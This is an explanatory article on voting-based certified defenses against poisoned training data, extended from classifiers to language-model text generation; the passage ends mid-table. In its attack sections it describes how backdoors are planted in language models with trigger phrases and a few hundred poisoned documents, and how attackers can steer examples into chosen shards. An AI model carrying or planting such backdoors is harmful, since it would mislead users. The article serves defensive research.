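# Partition-and-aggregate defenses against poisoned training data in generative models

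## Poisoned training data and the voting defense for classifiers

Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. Language models are vulnerable to it because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the public web, which almost anyone can edit, and then refine them on smaller collections that outside contractors often help to write. One response is to find and delete the bad examples. In a partition-and-aggregate defense, the developer instead keeps all the data, splits it into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each part, and combines the outputs so that a few bad parts cannot decide the result.

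For classifiers (models that pick one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam"), a short mathematical proof shows that this method's answer to a given input cannot change if the number of changed training examples stays within a certain limit. Models that write text are a harder case because a response is a long sequence of choices, each of which depends on the ones before it.

### Poisoning with and without a trigger

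The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, according to a catalogue of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In 2008 researchers showed that an attacker could poison a spam filter by sending spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. A filter trained on such mail learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and threw out more legitimate messages.

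For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a false claim in the training text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) tested this by adding medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a training set. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The false claims had this effect without a secret phrase to trigger them.

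A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made each poisoned document from the opening of an ordinary document (up to 1,000 characters), followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. A model trained on enough of these documents wrote normal prose until the trigger appeared, and then wrote gibberish. In a second version, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. An ordinary evaluation can easily miss either backdoor because the test questions don't contain the trigger.

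Poisoning a text classifier works similarly. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the attacker inserts trigger phrases into 3% of the training examples and relabels those examples as the target class.

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents did not work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack's success therefore depended mostly on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. This matters when judging a voting defense, because its guarantee is also stated as a number of examples rather than a percentage.

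### How a language model generates

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce, a probability of coming next. After "Dissolve the copper sulfate in", the token "water" might get a probability of 0.7, "warm" 0.1 and "the" 0.05, while tens of thousands of other tokens share the rest. A program then chooses either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it reaches a token that marks the end.

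The next token $y_i$ comes from a distribution that depends on the prompt $x$ and all the previous tokens $y_0, \dots, y_{i-1}$, so an early choice affects every later one.

The voting defense began with classifiers, which have a much simpler task than generative models. A classifier chooses one label for each input, from a list that may have only ten entries.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described what they believed to be the first certified defense against an attacker who may insert and delete arbitrary training examples. A certificate here is a proof, for one input, that no change of at most $k$ training examples can alter the output. The largest $k$ for which the proof goes through is the certified radius. (Levine and Feizi use the letter $k$ for the number of parts. Here $k$ always counts changed examples, and $S$ is the number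 of parts.)

The developer first splits the data into $S$ disjoint parts, called shards, using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a piece of data into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by $S$ determines the shard. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. With 20 shards, an image whose pixel values sum to 30,127 goes to shard 7, because dividing 30,127 by 20 leaves a remainder of 7.

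This simple rule assigns each example to a shard based only on the example itself, which is the property the proof requires. If the developer instead put the first thousand examples of the file into one shard, the next thousand into another, and so on, an attacker could change every shard by inserting a single example at the top of the file, because the insertion would push one example across every boundary.

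Next the developer trains one classifier on each shard alone. This is the shard model. Training has to be deterministic, so that the same shard always yields the same model. Training a neural network normally involves chance, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each shard and fix the random seed, using the number of the shard as its seed. (Giving all the shards the same seed would also satisfy the proof, but the shard models then tend to make more of the same mistakes, and in most of their experiments the vote was slightly less accurate.)

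Levine and Feizi also recomputed the constants used to scale input images separately for each shard. The code for their baseline took these constants from the whole training set, even when it trained on a small subset, so one inserted image would have slightly changed every model. The proof requires the untouched models to stay exactly the same.

To classify a new input, the defense takes one vote from each shard model and outputs the label with the most votes, even if that label has no majority. It breaks ties by choosing the label that comes first in a fixed order.

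### The proof

Call the number of votes for the winning label $V_1$ and the number for the runner-up $V_2$. The lead is $V_1 - V_2$.

Inserting or deleting one training example changes only one shard, because the hash function assigns each example to exactly one shard. The other $S-1$ shards stay the same, and since training is deterministic, their models and votes do too. The proof assumes the worst case, in which one bad example gives the attacker full control of the affected shard's model, and therefore of one vote.

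Changing that vote does the most harm when it moves from the winner to the runner-up. The winner loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead falls by 2. Any other change does less harm. For example, moving the shard model's vote from a third label to the runner-up lowers the lead by only 1.

After $k$ insertions or deletions at most $k$ votes have moved, and the lead is still at least $V_1 - V_2 - 2k$. The winner stays strictly ahead if this number is at least 1, so the condition is

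$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

The same argument covers the other labels, because each started at least as far behind the winner as the runner-up did, and the attacker can move only $k$ votes whichever label it favours.

Suppose 20 shards vote 14, 4 and 2 for three labels. The lead is 10, and the largest $k$ with $2k+1 \le 10$ is 4. Four poisoned shards could change the count to 10, 8 and 2, and the first label would still win. Five could make it 9, 9 and 2, a tie that is broken by a fixed order of the labels. The certified radius is therefore 5 if the winning label comes first in that order, and 4 otherwise. Levine and Feizi include this tie-breaking bonus in their theorem, and it adds at most one to the radius.

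Several poisoned examples in the same shard can change only one vote, so the proof's limit applies to the number of poisoned shards, those with at least one poisoned example. Stating the limit in examples covers the worst case, where each one lands in a different shard. This case is realistic because an attacker who knows the hash function can compute in advance where an example will go and keep making trivial edits until it lands in a useful shard.

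Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because it deletes the old version and inserts a new one. The two versions usually have different hash values, so they can fall in different shards. If the old version leaves shard 7 and the new one enters shard 12, both shards change and the attacker controls two votes. A certificate with $k = 4$ therefore covers four insertions, four deletions, or two arbitrary edits. Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the size of the symmetric difference between the original and poisoned training sets, which is the number of examples that appear in only one of them.

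Edits that the hash function ignores are an exception. A hash that sums the pixels ignores the label, so an image with a changed label stays in its shard and the attacker can change only one vote. With text, any edit to the wording would normally change a hash of the whole example.

### Certifying from data that may already be bad

In practice the developer doesn't have a clean training set, so the votes come from models trained on the available data, including any poison in it. It may seem odd that such votes could certify anything.

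The guarantee does not assume an unpoisoned training set, because the argument works from poisoned data to clean data as well as the reverse. If the shard models trained on the data at hand give a lead of at least $2k+1$, then every training set within $k$ changes of that data gives the same winner. If the attacker made at most $k$ changes, the clean training set is one of these, so the answer is the one that clean data would have produced. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) stress this point in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, where they apply the method to text.

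The defense assumes that the attacker changed at most $k$ examples. The developer can't tell from the votes how many examples the attacker changed, so they have to judge from other information whether 4, or 40, is a safe upper limit. An attacker who changed many more than $k$ could have produced the large lead in the votes.

### Just under half

The best possible case is a unanimous vote. With $S$ votes for one label and none for any other the lead is $S$, and the condition $2k + 1 \le S$ means that $k$ must be smaller than $S/2$. With 20 shards that is 9, which leaves a vote of 11 to 9. With 500 shards it is 249. (The tie rule can stretch these to exactly half if the winning label comes first in the order.)

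A better way of counting the votes would not get around this. Suppose ten shard models choose A and ten choose B. The clean answer might be A, with an attacker behind the votes for B, or the reverse. The votes are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the votes gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one.

The radius is smaller when the shard models disagree, and it can be very small compared with actual attacks. If the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues are scattered at random over 20 shards, each shard receives 12 or 13 of them on average. The chance that any shard receives none is below one in ten thousand, so the proof guarantees nothing against this attack. With 500 shards and a unanimous vote, the certificate covers 249 changes, one fewer than the attack used.

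A dozen poisoned documents may well be too few to plant the backdoor in a shard model, given that a hundred failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The proof can't take this into account because it assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a shard model. A voting defense may therefore do much better against a given attack than its certificate guarantees, but only tests can establish by how much.

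### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three standard image datasets: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes). Their main measure is the attack size at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified. The results are from 2020 and are limited to small images and small networks.

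| Images | Shards | Training images per shard (about) | Accuracy of a single shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions tolerated for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
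| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On MNIST the method tolerates over 500 inserted images, about 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 it tolerates nine, or 0.018%. (The last entry for CIFAR-10 is empty because the vote is right on fewer than half of the test images to begin with.)

The difference arises because a shard model needs more data to classify photographs well than to classify digits. A shard model trained on twenty digits is right about half of the time, and its mistakes are spread over the nine other digits, so the correct label still has a large lead among 3,000 votes. In the rows with about 50 images per shard, a shard model reaches 77% accuracy on digits and 23% on photographs.

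The developer of the CIFAR-10 classifier faces a tradeoff in choosing the number of shards. With 50 shards, a unanimous vote could tolerate at most about 25 changes, but the actual votes are far from unanimous and tolerate only nine. With 250 shards, the maximum rises to about 125, but each shard model learns from only 200 photographs, so the models disagree more and the number of tolerated changes falls to five.

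A second experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Levine and Feizi considered a weaker attacker who can change labels but not images. Because the images can be trusted, all the shard models can share visual features learned from the entire unlabelled training set, and only the labels have to be split among the shards. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, the accuracy of a single shard model rose from 35% to 86%, and half of the test images were safe against 124 changed labels, which is nearly the maximum possible with that many shards. The two experiments assume different attackers, but they use the same images and number of shards, and the votes became nearly unanimous once each shard model had enough to learn from.

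Language-model versions of the defense get a similar benefit when every shard model starts from the same pretrained model and only the fine-tuning data is split into shards. Here too, the proof covers only the data in the shards, so whatever the shard models share must be trustworthy.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, applied the defense to a larger problem, a reduced-resolution ImageNet with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, using between 3 and 16 shards. By the formula above, a unanimous vote of 16 tolerates seven changes, so a much larger training set did not by itself produce a larger certificate. Later methods have increased the radius by splitting the data better and by using run-off voting. Related defenses train on random samples instead of fixed shards, which gives a guarantee that holds with high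 probability. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, still describe voting among models trained on different parts or samples of the data as the most popular approach to provable robustness against poisoning.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that a limited amount of poisoning would not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. If a mistake is so common in the training data that all 20 shard models learn it, they vote for it unanimously, and the wrong answer receives the largest certificate possible with 20 shards. Levine and Feizi therefore report certified accuracy, which counts an image only if its answer is both certified and correct. Computing it requires a test set with known answers, which a user with a new question does not have.

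It also does not show that any shard is clean. In the example with 20 shards and a lead of 10, every shard might already contain poison. Changing four more examples still could not alter the result, but that guarantee would be of little use.

Wang and Feizi point out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, where the attacker also modifies the input at test time, as long as the modification would not succeed without poisoned training data. This is because each certificate applies to one exact input. If the input contains a trigger phrase, the models vote on the text with the phrase in it, and a sufficient lead proves that clean training data would have led to the same answer on that text. It does not prove that the answer would be the same without the phrase. Some phrases mislead even unpoisoned models, and the certificate does not protect against those.

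Each input also gets its own certificate. Levine and Feizi let the attacker choose a new set of insertions for each test image, up to the full limit every time, so "half of the test images at nine insertions" means that for each of those images, no set of nine insertions can change the classifier's answer. Changing many answers with one set of insertions would be harder, and the per-input figures don't account for that.

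### Two obstacles in text

The voting defense for classifiers applies unchanged to the first token of a language model's response. The vocabulary serves as the set of labels, the shard models vote on the token, and the vote yields a certificate. For later tokens, Ghitu and Wicker identify two difficulties that a proof about single labels does not address.

Each token depends on the tokens before it. Suppose the shard models write "Add 2.3 g of copper sulfate and heat to 60 °C", and "60" wins its vote by a lead of 10. Taken alone, this token is safe against four changed examples. But the shard models voted on it given the words "Add 2.3 g of copper sulfate and heat to". If "Add" won by a lead of only 1, a single changed example can turn it into "Pipette", and every shard model then receives a different input for the rest of the sentence. The certificate of 4 for "60" is then invalid, because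 it applies only when the preceding words are unchanged.

One could avoid the dependence by letting each shard model write its whole response and then voting once among the finished texts. The proof still applies, since it doesn't depend on the number of labels. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a response of 100 tokens, the figures that Ghitu and Wicker use, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible responses, or roughly $10^{470}$. Models that agree on the substance will still word it slightly differently, and the vote counts each wording as a separate option. If 20 shard models write 20 slightly different versions of the same correct answer, every version gets one vote and the lead is zero.

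## What a guarantee for generated text should promise

A vote on whole responses counts any two that differ in wording as different answers. Some texts need that strictness, but many don't, so a developer has to decide what the guarantee should rule out before choosing how to split the data or combine the models.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker illustrate the choice with two pairs of responses. In the first, an instruction to add 2.3 g of copper sulfate and heat the solution to 60 °C becomes an instruction to pipette 2.2 g of a different copper compound and heat to 59 °C. The sentences look alike, but a chemist needs the exact compound, mass and temperature. Even "add" and "pipette" describe different procedures.

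In the second pair, the original advice on cleaning a kitchen surface begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water. The altered advice begins with "To", a harmless change, but it recommends bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed and could hurt someone.

Stability means that poisoning within the budget cannot change the generated text at all, which is what the chemist needs. Validity means that such poisoning cannot produce a specified harmful text, though it may change the response in other ways, and this is enough for the cleaning advice.

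To state this formally, let $f$ be the whole voting system trained on the data $D$, and $\tilde f$ the same system trained on a poisoned version $\tilde D$. The set $\mathcal{B}_k(D)$ contains every training set that the attacker can reach from $D$ with at most $k$ insertions or deletions. The tokens of the response to a prompt $x$ are $f(x)[0]$, $f(x)[1]$ and so on. Token $i$ is $k$-stable at $x$ if

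$$\max_{\tilde D \in \mathcal{B}_k(D)} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x)[i] \neq \tilde f(x)[i]\big] = 0.$$

The bracket is 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 if they match, so a maximum of 0 means no training set the attacker can produce changes the token.

The definition of validity starts from a harmful sentence with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$. The response is valid at position $i$ if

$$\max_{\tilde D \in \mathcal{B}_k(D)} \mathbb{1}\big[\tilde f(x + t_1 \dots t_{i-1})[0] = t_i\big] = 0.$$

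Here the models receive the prompt followed by the first $i-1$ tokens of the harmful sentence, and no poisoned training set the attacker could produce makes them continue with that sentence's next token. In the cleaning advice example, one check gives the models the prompt and the words "To sanitize the counter-top you should mix bleach with", and rules out "ammonia" as the next word.

The two properties can withstand very different amounts of poisoning. Suppose 20 shard models vote on the first word, with 10 votes for "You", 9 for "For" and 1 for "To". Moving one vote from "You" to "For" changes the winner, so the word is not stable against even one poisoned example. Making "To" win requires changing at least six votes. With only two possible outputs, the two properties would be the same, because changing the answer would always produce the other one.

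Ghitu and Wicker define a token's radius as the smallest number of changes with which an attack could succeed, which is one more than the largest number with which no attack can succeed. For a passage of several tokens, they take the smallest radius at any position. Stability requires this because one changed token breaks it. For validity, this choice is cautious because the attacker has to obtain every token of the harmful sentence, so one well-protected token would be enough to keep the full sentence from appearing.

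The first word sometimes matters more than it does in the cleaning example. Some attacks on safety training change the start of a refusal from "Sorry, I cannot help" to "Sure, I can help", and the model then tends to comply. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also measure the stability of the first token on its own.

A single response can use both properties. In one example, an assistant transfers money for a client. The opening tokens have a stability certificate, and the critical details of the transfer have a validity certificate against other valid instructions. If a detail's radius is too small, the software can highlight it in red so that the user checks it by hand.

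### Counting examples or sources

Both definitions limit the attacker to $k$ changed examples. Ghitu and Wicker otherwise assume a very strong attacker, who knows the model architecture, the dataset, the training order and the training settings, and can change an example's text, its label or both.

Counting examples suits data scraped from the web, where an attacker controls only a tiny share of the pages. It is a poor fit for purchased data, since a company adapting a language model may buy instruction data from several vendors or license specialist texts from partners, and a dishonest vendor can corrupt everything it delivers. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) considers such an attacker, who also knows the task, the pretrained model and the skill the buyer wants to teach.

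Suppose five vendors supply 10,000 examples each, and the developer uses a hash function to spread all 50,000 over 500 shards. A dishonest vendor then has about 20 examples in every shard and can corrupt all 10,000, but a certificate covers at most 249 changes. If the developer instead makes each vendor's data one shard, the dishonest vendor controls one vote out of five. The proof for classifiers still holds with "vendor" in place of "example", so a unanimous vote tolerates two dishonest vendors, however many of their examples they corrupt.

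Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for classifiers in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) proves that the predicted label stays the same if the number of malicious clients is small enough, even if those clients tamper with all their local data and the updates they send. *FLCert* (2022) also states its guarantee as a number of malicious clients.

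Narang and colleagues rely on experiments rather than a certificate, and they make two assumptions. The developer has to know which source supplied each example, though not which sources are honest. And more sources must teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one:

$$|S_b| > \max_i |S_{c_i}|,$$

where $S_b$ is the set of sources whose data teaches the benefit $b$, and $S_{c_i}$ is the set whose data teaches the unwanted behaviour $c_i$.

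This assumption does not require a majority of clean sources. In one of the paper's experiments, all four models learn the intended task and three of them also learn to give bad medical advice. The assumption holds because four is more than three, but a majority vote on a medical question could easily go to the bad advice. The developer cannot observe the two sets and, as with $k$, has to judge from other information whether the assumption is reasonable.

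Counting sources also makes sense when data is corrupted by accident. Narang and colleagues describe a case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on bird names, at first overlooking that the names were archaic, and found that it behaved as if it were the nineteenth century in unrelated conversations. A mistake like this affects a whole dataset rather than a small number of examples.

The method's weak point is the identity of the sources. One actor posing as several vendors can create the agreement that the method relies on, as Narang and colleagues acknowledge. Two honest vendors who copy from the same poisoned website would also count as two bad sources. Contracts give a developer some way to check where data came from, but on the open web an attacker can cheaply set up new accounts and sites, so the number of apparent sources means little.

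### Prompts that contain a trigger

Ghitu and Wicker treat triggers as a possible consequence of poisoning, not as a separate power of the attacker. The mathematics of their certificates applies to triggered prompts, even though they list triggered backdoors among the threats that "remain critical open challenges".

Let $x$ be an ordinary prompt and $x'$ the same prompt with the trigger added. As with classifiers, a certificate computed on $x'$ shows that the response to $x'$ is the one that clean data would have given, provided the attacker stayed within the budget. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, set the same goal for classifiers: the prediction on an input with the trigger should not depend on whether the training data contained the backdoor. (Their certificate limits the total size of the planted patterns rather than the number of poisoned examples.)

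A certificate for $x$ gives no protection on $x'$. Suppose the attacker poisons nine of 20 shards. On $x$ the poisoned models behave normally, all 20 models agree, and the certificate covers nine changes. On $x'$ the nine poisoned models vote for the attacker's token. The eleven clean models also have the trigger in their input. If they split six to five between two reasonable tokens, the attacker's token wins with nine votes, even though the attacker stayed within the budget certified for $x$.

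A certificate computed on $x'$ would have revealed the weakness, because the lead there is only three, which covers only a single change. But the developer doesn't know the trigger, so certificates for a test set of ordinary prompts don't cover the triggered ones. In this sense, Ghitu and Wicker are right to call the problem unsolved. The system could instead compute a certificate for every prompt as it arrives, since it has to collect the votes anyway, and withhold any response whose lead is too small.

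Even this fails if the attacker exceeds the budget. If the backdoor is planted in all 20 shard models, the trigger might make them all vote for the attacker's word, and the system would not withhold it.

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose a way to combine several models when some may be unsafe. They expect it to help more against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more models than the method tolerates, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models, no matter how their developers trained them.

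Another idea is to certify that small changes to an ordinary input cannot change the output, so that adding a trigger has no effect. According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), this works only for triggers that are small changes, not for semantic triggers, which are part of the input's content. It can also damage the model, because some small changes should change the output. A line across the top of a handwritten 1 turns it into a 7, and in a laboratory question "2.3 g" and "23 g" differ by one character.

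### Describing the harmful text

Stability does not require the developer to describe harm. If the clean response is harmless and poisoning cannot change it, the attacker cannot replace it with harmful text, however that text is worded. Validity is easier to achieve, but the developer has to specify what the attacker must not be able to produce.

The formal definition of validity covers one exact sentence. Suppose a certificate rules out "To sanitize the counter-top you should mix bleach with ammonia" for up to five changes. An attacker could aim for "To disinfect the counter, combine ammonia and bleach" instead, and one poisoned example might be enough to produce it. Once the response contains "disinfect", the shard models are predicting from a different text, and the votes behind the certificate don't show what those models will generate next. The original sentence could also appear after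 a harmless opening, because the definition only covers it directly after the prompt.

Ghitu and Wicker deal with part of this problem in an experiment on pairs of responses, one harmless and one helpful but possibly unsafe. They use the possibly unsafe response as the text to rule out. Since a model is unlikely to write exactly that text, they assume it has already written the beginning and test whether poisoning could make it write the rest. This is a cautious way to test the listed text, but it doesn't cover paraphrases.

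The developer can list more phrases, but the set is safe against $k$ changes only if every phrase in it is, so the phrase with the smallest radius determines the guarantee. The list also grows quickly. A sentence with ten places that each allow three expressions has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, wordings, and the same advice can be written with many other sentence structures.

Listing harmful outputs works much better when there are few possible outputs. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker train a model to choose among 150 software tools and count every other valid tool call as harmful. An attacker can't evade the list by paraphrasing, because the software accepts only calls in a fixed format. With every valid alternative on the list, validity comes close to stability, because it rules out a different working call, though not a malformed one.

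For ordinary prose, Kalai and colleagues offer a guarantee that doesn't require a list of unsafe texts. The probability of an unsafe response is at most a chosen factor $R$ times the average probability of such a response among the $s$ safest models, where $s$ is the number of models that the developer assumes to be safe. This bound holds for every possible set of unsafe texts at once, such as the set of all responses that recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, in any wording and at any point in the response.

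In exchange, the developer gets a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that the harmful text cannot appear. If the safe models give the dangerous advice once in a million responses and $R$ is 10, the combined system gives it at most once in 100,000. If the safe models give it often, the bound gives no useful protection. The method also relies on abstention, returning no answer when the models do not agree enough. Kalai and colleagues point out that a set of unsafe texts cannot describe harm that builds up over several exchanges.

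The bound already covers an attacker who controls the unsafe models, because it allows those models to behave in any way. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that such an attacker sharply weakens the method's security, but if $s$ models really are safe, the attacker can raise the risk only as far as the bound.

Narang and colleagues don't require a description of the unwanted behaviour either, because they look for behaviour the sources share. Differences in wording cause trouble here too, since they can hide agreement on something useful. In one of their experiments, two sources each teach a model to end its responses with a joke, but one introduces it with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". A rule that compares only exact tokens finds little agreement between the two models at that point and usually drops the joke.

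## Splitting the data: how many shards, and how much clean data in each

After deciding what to guarantee, a developer has to choose how many shards to make. Splitting 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 shards of 100 lets the defense tolerate up to 249 poisoned shards, while splitting them into 20 shards of 2,500 lets it tolerate only 9. But with 500 shards, each model has to learn its task from 100 examples.

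If $N$ examples go into shards of $m$ examples each, there are $N/m$ shards, and the limit of just under half becomes

$$k < \frac{N}{2m}.$$

The tolerable share of poisoned data, $k/N$, is therefore below $1/(2m)$, which depends only on the size of a shard. Shards of 100 examples tolerate less than 0.5% poison, and shards of 2,500 less than 0.02%. A larger dataset raises the number of poisoned examples the defense can tolerate, but not this limit on their share. A developer using shards of 2,500 would need 501 of them, or about 1.25 million examples, to tolerate the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for their backdoor.

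### How accuracy falls as shards are added

Wang and Feizi measured how much accuracy is lost by splitting the data on their reduced-resolution ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In the last column of the table, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among 100 guesses.

| Shards | Images per shard (about) | Accuracy of a single shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the vote with 100 guesses |
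|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no split) | 1,281,000 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% |
| 3 | 427,000 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 92.70% |
| 4 | 320,000 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 91.95% |
| 7 | 183,000 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 88.72% |
| 9 | 142,000 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 86.85% |
| 16 | 80,000 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 83.17% |

Splitting the data into three shards lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points and lets a unanimous vote tolerate one poisoned image. Sixteen shards lower it by 34 points and let the vote tolerate seven. The loss is much smaller when the model is allowed 100 guesses, because a shard model needs less data to get roughly the right answer than to get exactly the right one.

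Wang and Feizi gave the shard models narrower layers than the single model had, to save computing time. Each model made the same number of passes over its own data, so a model with a quarter of the images took a quarter of the training steps. The narrower layers don't explain much of the loss. A network half as wide as the original reached 50.72% when it trained on all the images, but 24.02% when it trained on one of four shards.

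Voting was 3 to 8 points more accurate than a single shard model. The gain was far larger on handwritten digits, where Levine and Feizi got 93% accuracy from models that were right half the time. Wang and Feizi conclude that, in practice, the shard models need decent accuracy themselves, and they suggest a rule of thumb called the data-to-complexity ratio. The developer estimates how many examples one model needs to come close to the target accuracy, then divides the dataset size by that number. If 2,500 of 50,000 examples are enough, the data supports about 20 shards.

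The estimate takes little compute because the developer can train one model on a small part of the data before committing to a full set. In the experiment with 16 shards, one shard model took about 12 minutes to train, compared with 5.3 hours for a single model trained on all the data.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The same ratio appears in a conjecture about every possible defense. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, no defense that trains on $N$ examples can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If a task takes 100 examples to learn, the limit for a training set of 50,000 would be on the order of 500 poisoned examples.

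The formal version concerns a single input $x_0$ whose most likely label is $y_0$. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict $y_0$ with at least a fixed probability $\tau$. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and may insert and delete examples. The conjecture is that, against any learner, this attacker can reduce the probability of $y_0$ to that of a random guess by changing, on average, at most a constant times $N/n$ examples. The limit can differ between inputs because some take more examples to learn. A handwritten 8, for example, usually takes more than a 1.

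Intuitively, once an attacker has poisoned $N/n$ of the $N$ examples, a random $n$ of them contain one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs $n$ examples can then no longer count on getting a clean set.

Wang and colleagues prove results of this form for three kinds of classification task:

- In the easiest, the learner can already tell which inputs belong together and only has to find the right name for each of $c$ groups. This takes on the order of $c$ examples, and poisoning a share of about $1/c$ of the data defeats any defense.
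- In the hardest, there are $M$ possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to memorize each one. This takes on the order of $M$ examples, and the attacker needs a share of about $1/M$.
- In the third, each of $c$ classes is a round cloud of points (a Gaussian distribution), and the learner has to find the cloud whose centre is nearest to $x_0$. If $\Delta$ measures how clearly the nearest centre beats the second nearest, the learner needs at least on the order of $c/\Delta$ examples, and poisoning a share of about $\Delta/c$ is enough.

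The paper also gives a more general argument. Suppose the training data could come from either of two distributions, $U$ or $V$, with different correct answers. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A learner needs at least $\tau/\delta$ examples to tell them apart with confidence $\tau$. An attacker can make $N$ examples from $U$ look exactly like $N$ examples from $V$ by changing $\delta N$ of them on average. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the learner needs at least $100\tau$ examples, and the attacker changes 1% of the data on average.

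This argument gives only a minimum for $n$, as does the result for Gaussian clouds. The learner may need many more examples than the minimum, and then the attacker may have to change far more than $N/n$.

The conjecture as stated seems too pessimistic for tasks with very noisy labels. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes", but only 51% of the relevant training examples have that label. A learner that takes the majority label needs about $n = 2{,}500$ examples to answer "yes" 84% of the time, so with $N$ = 1 million examples, $N/n$ is 400. But "yes" leads by about 20,000 among those million examples, so an attacker has to insert about that many "no" examples to cancel the lead, which is 50 times the conjectured limit. With a split of 50.1% to 49.9%, the same calculation gives a factor of 500. The factor grows without bound as the split approaches even, so multiplying the limit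 by a constant can't fix the conjecture.

Weak evidence from many small shards can add up to a robust vote. This is why, on digits, 3,000 shards of 20 images tolerated more poison than 1,200 shards of 50.

Splitting $N$ training examples into shards of $n$ gives $N/n$ votes. If each shard model is more likely to choose the right answer than any other by a margin of $\tau$, the right answer leads by about $\tau N/n$ votes, and the defense tolerates about half that many poisoned examples. Where the conjecture holds and the shard models learn as efficiently as any learner can, no other defense could improve on this by more than a constant factor. Developers would then get stronger defenses mainly by finding learners that need less data.

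Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which means training on automatically varied copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the new shard models matched the old ones with half as much data, so the number of shards could double. The number of poisoned images tolerated also roughly doubled, at similar accuracy. On traffic signs, the new models needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the tolerance more than tripled. Augmentation may not explain all of the improvement, since the new models were also trained for three to five times as many passes over their data.

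A second test involved a rival defense that labels an image by its nearest neighbours, using hand-designed image features. This defense tolerated more poison than the voting defense when low accuracy was acceptable. When Wang and colleagues used a similar nearest-neighbour rule inside each shard, the voting defense became about as robust as the rival. This suggests that the rival's advantage came from how it learned rather than how it combined evidence.

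For language models, a much more powerful way to reduce $n$ is to fine-tune a model that has already learned the language. However, the proofs cover only classification, and a 100-token response requires many predictions, which may need different amounts of data.

### Poison that lands at random

The limits so far assume that every poisoned example lands in a different shard. An attacker who can't choose the shard will sometimes hit the same one twice. If a fraction $q$ of all examples is poisoned and the placement is random, a shard of $m$ examples contains no poison with probability

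$$(1-q)^m.$$

A shard of 100 examples has a 90% chance of containing no poisoned examples when 0.1% of the data is poisoned, a 50% chance at about 0.7%, and a 37% chance at 1%. At 10%, the chance is less than 0.003%, so even 500 shards would probably include no clean one.

The table compares worst-case and random placement for 50,000 examples and a unanimous vote.

| Examples per shard | Shards | Poisoned examples tolerated in the worst case | As a share of the data | Share at which random poison touches half of the shards |
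|---|---|---|---|---|
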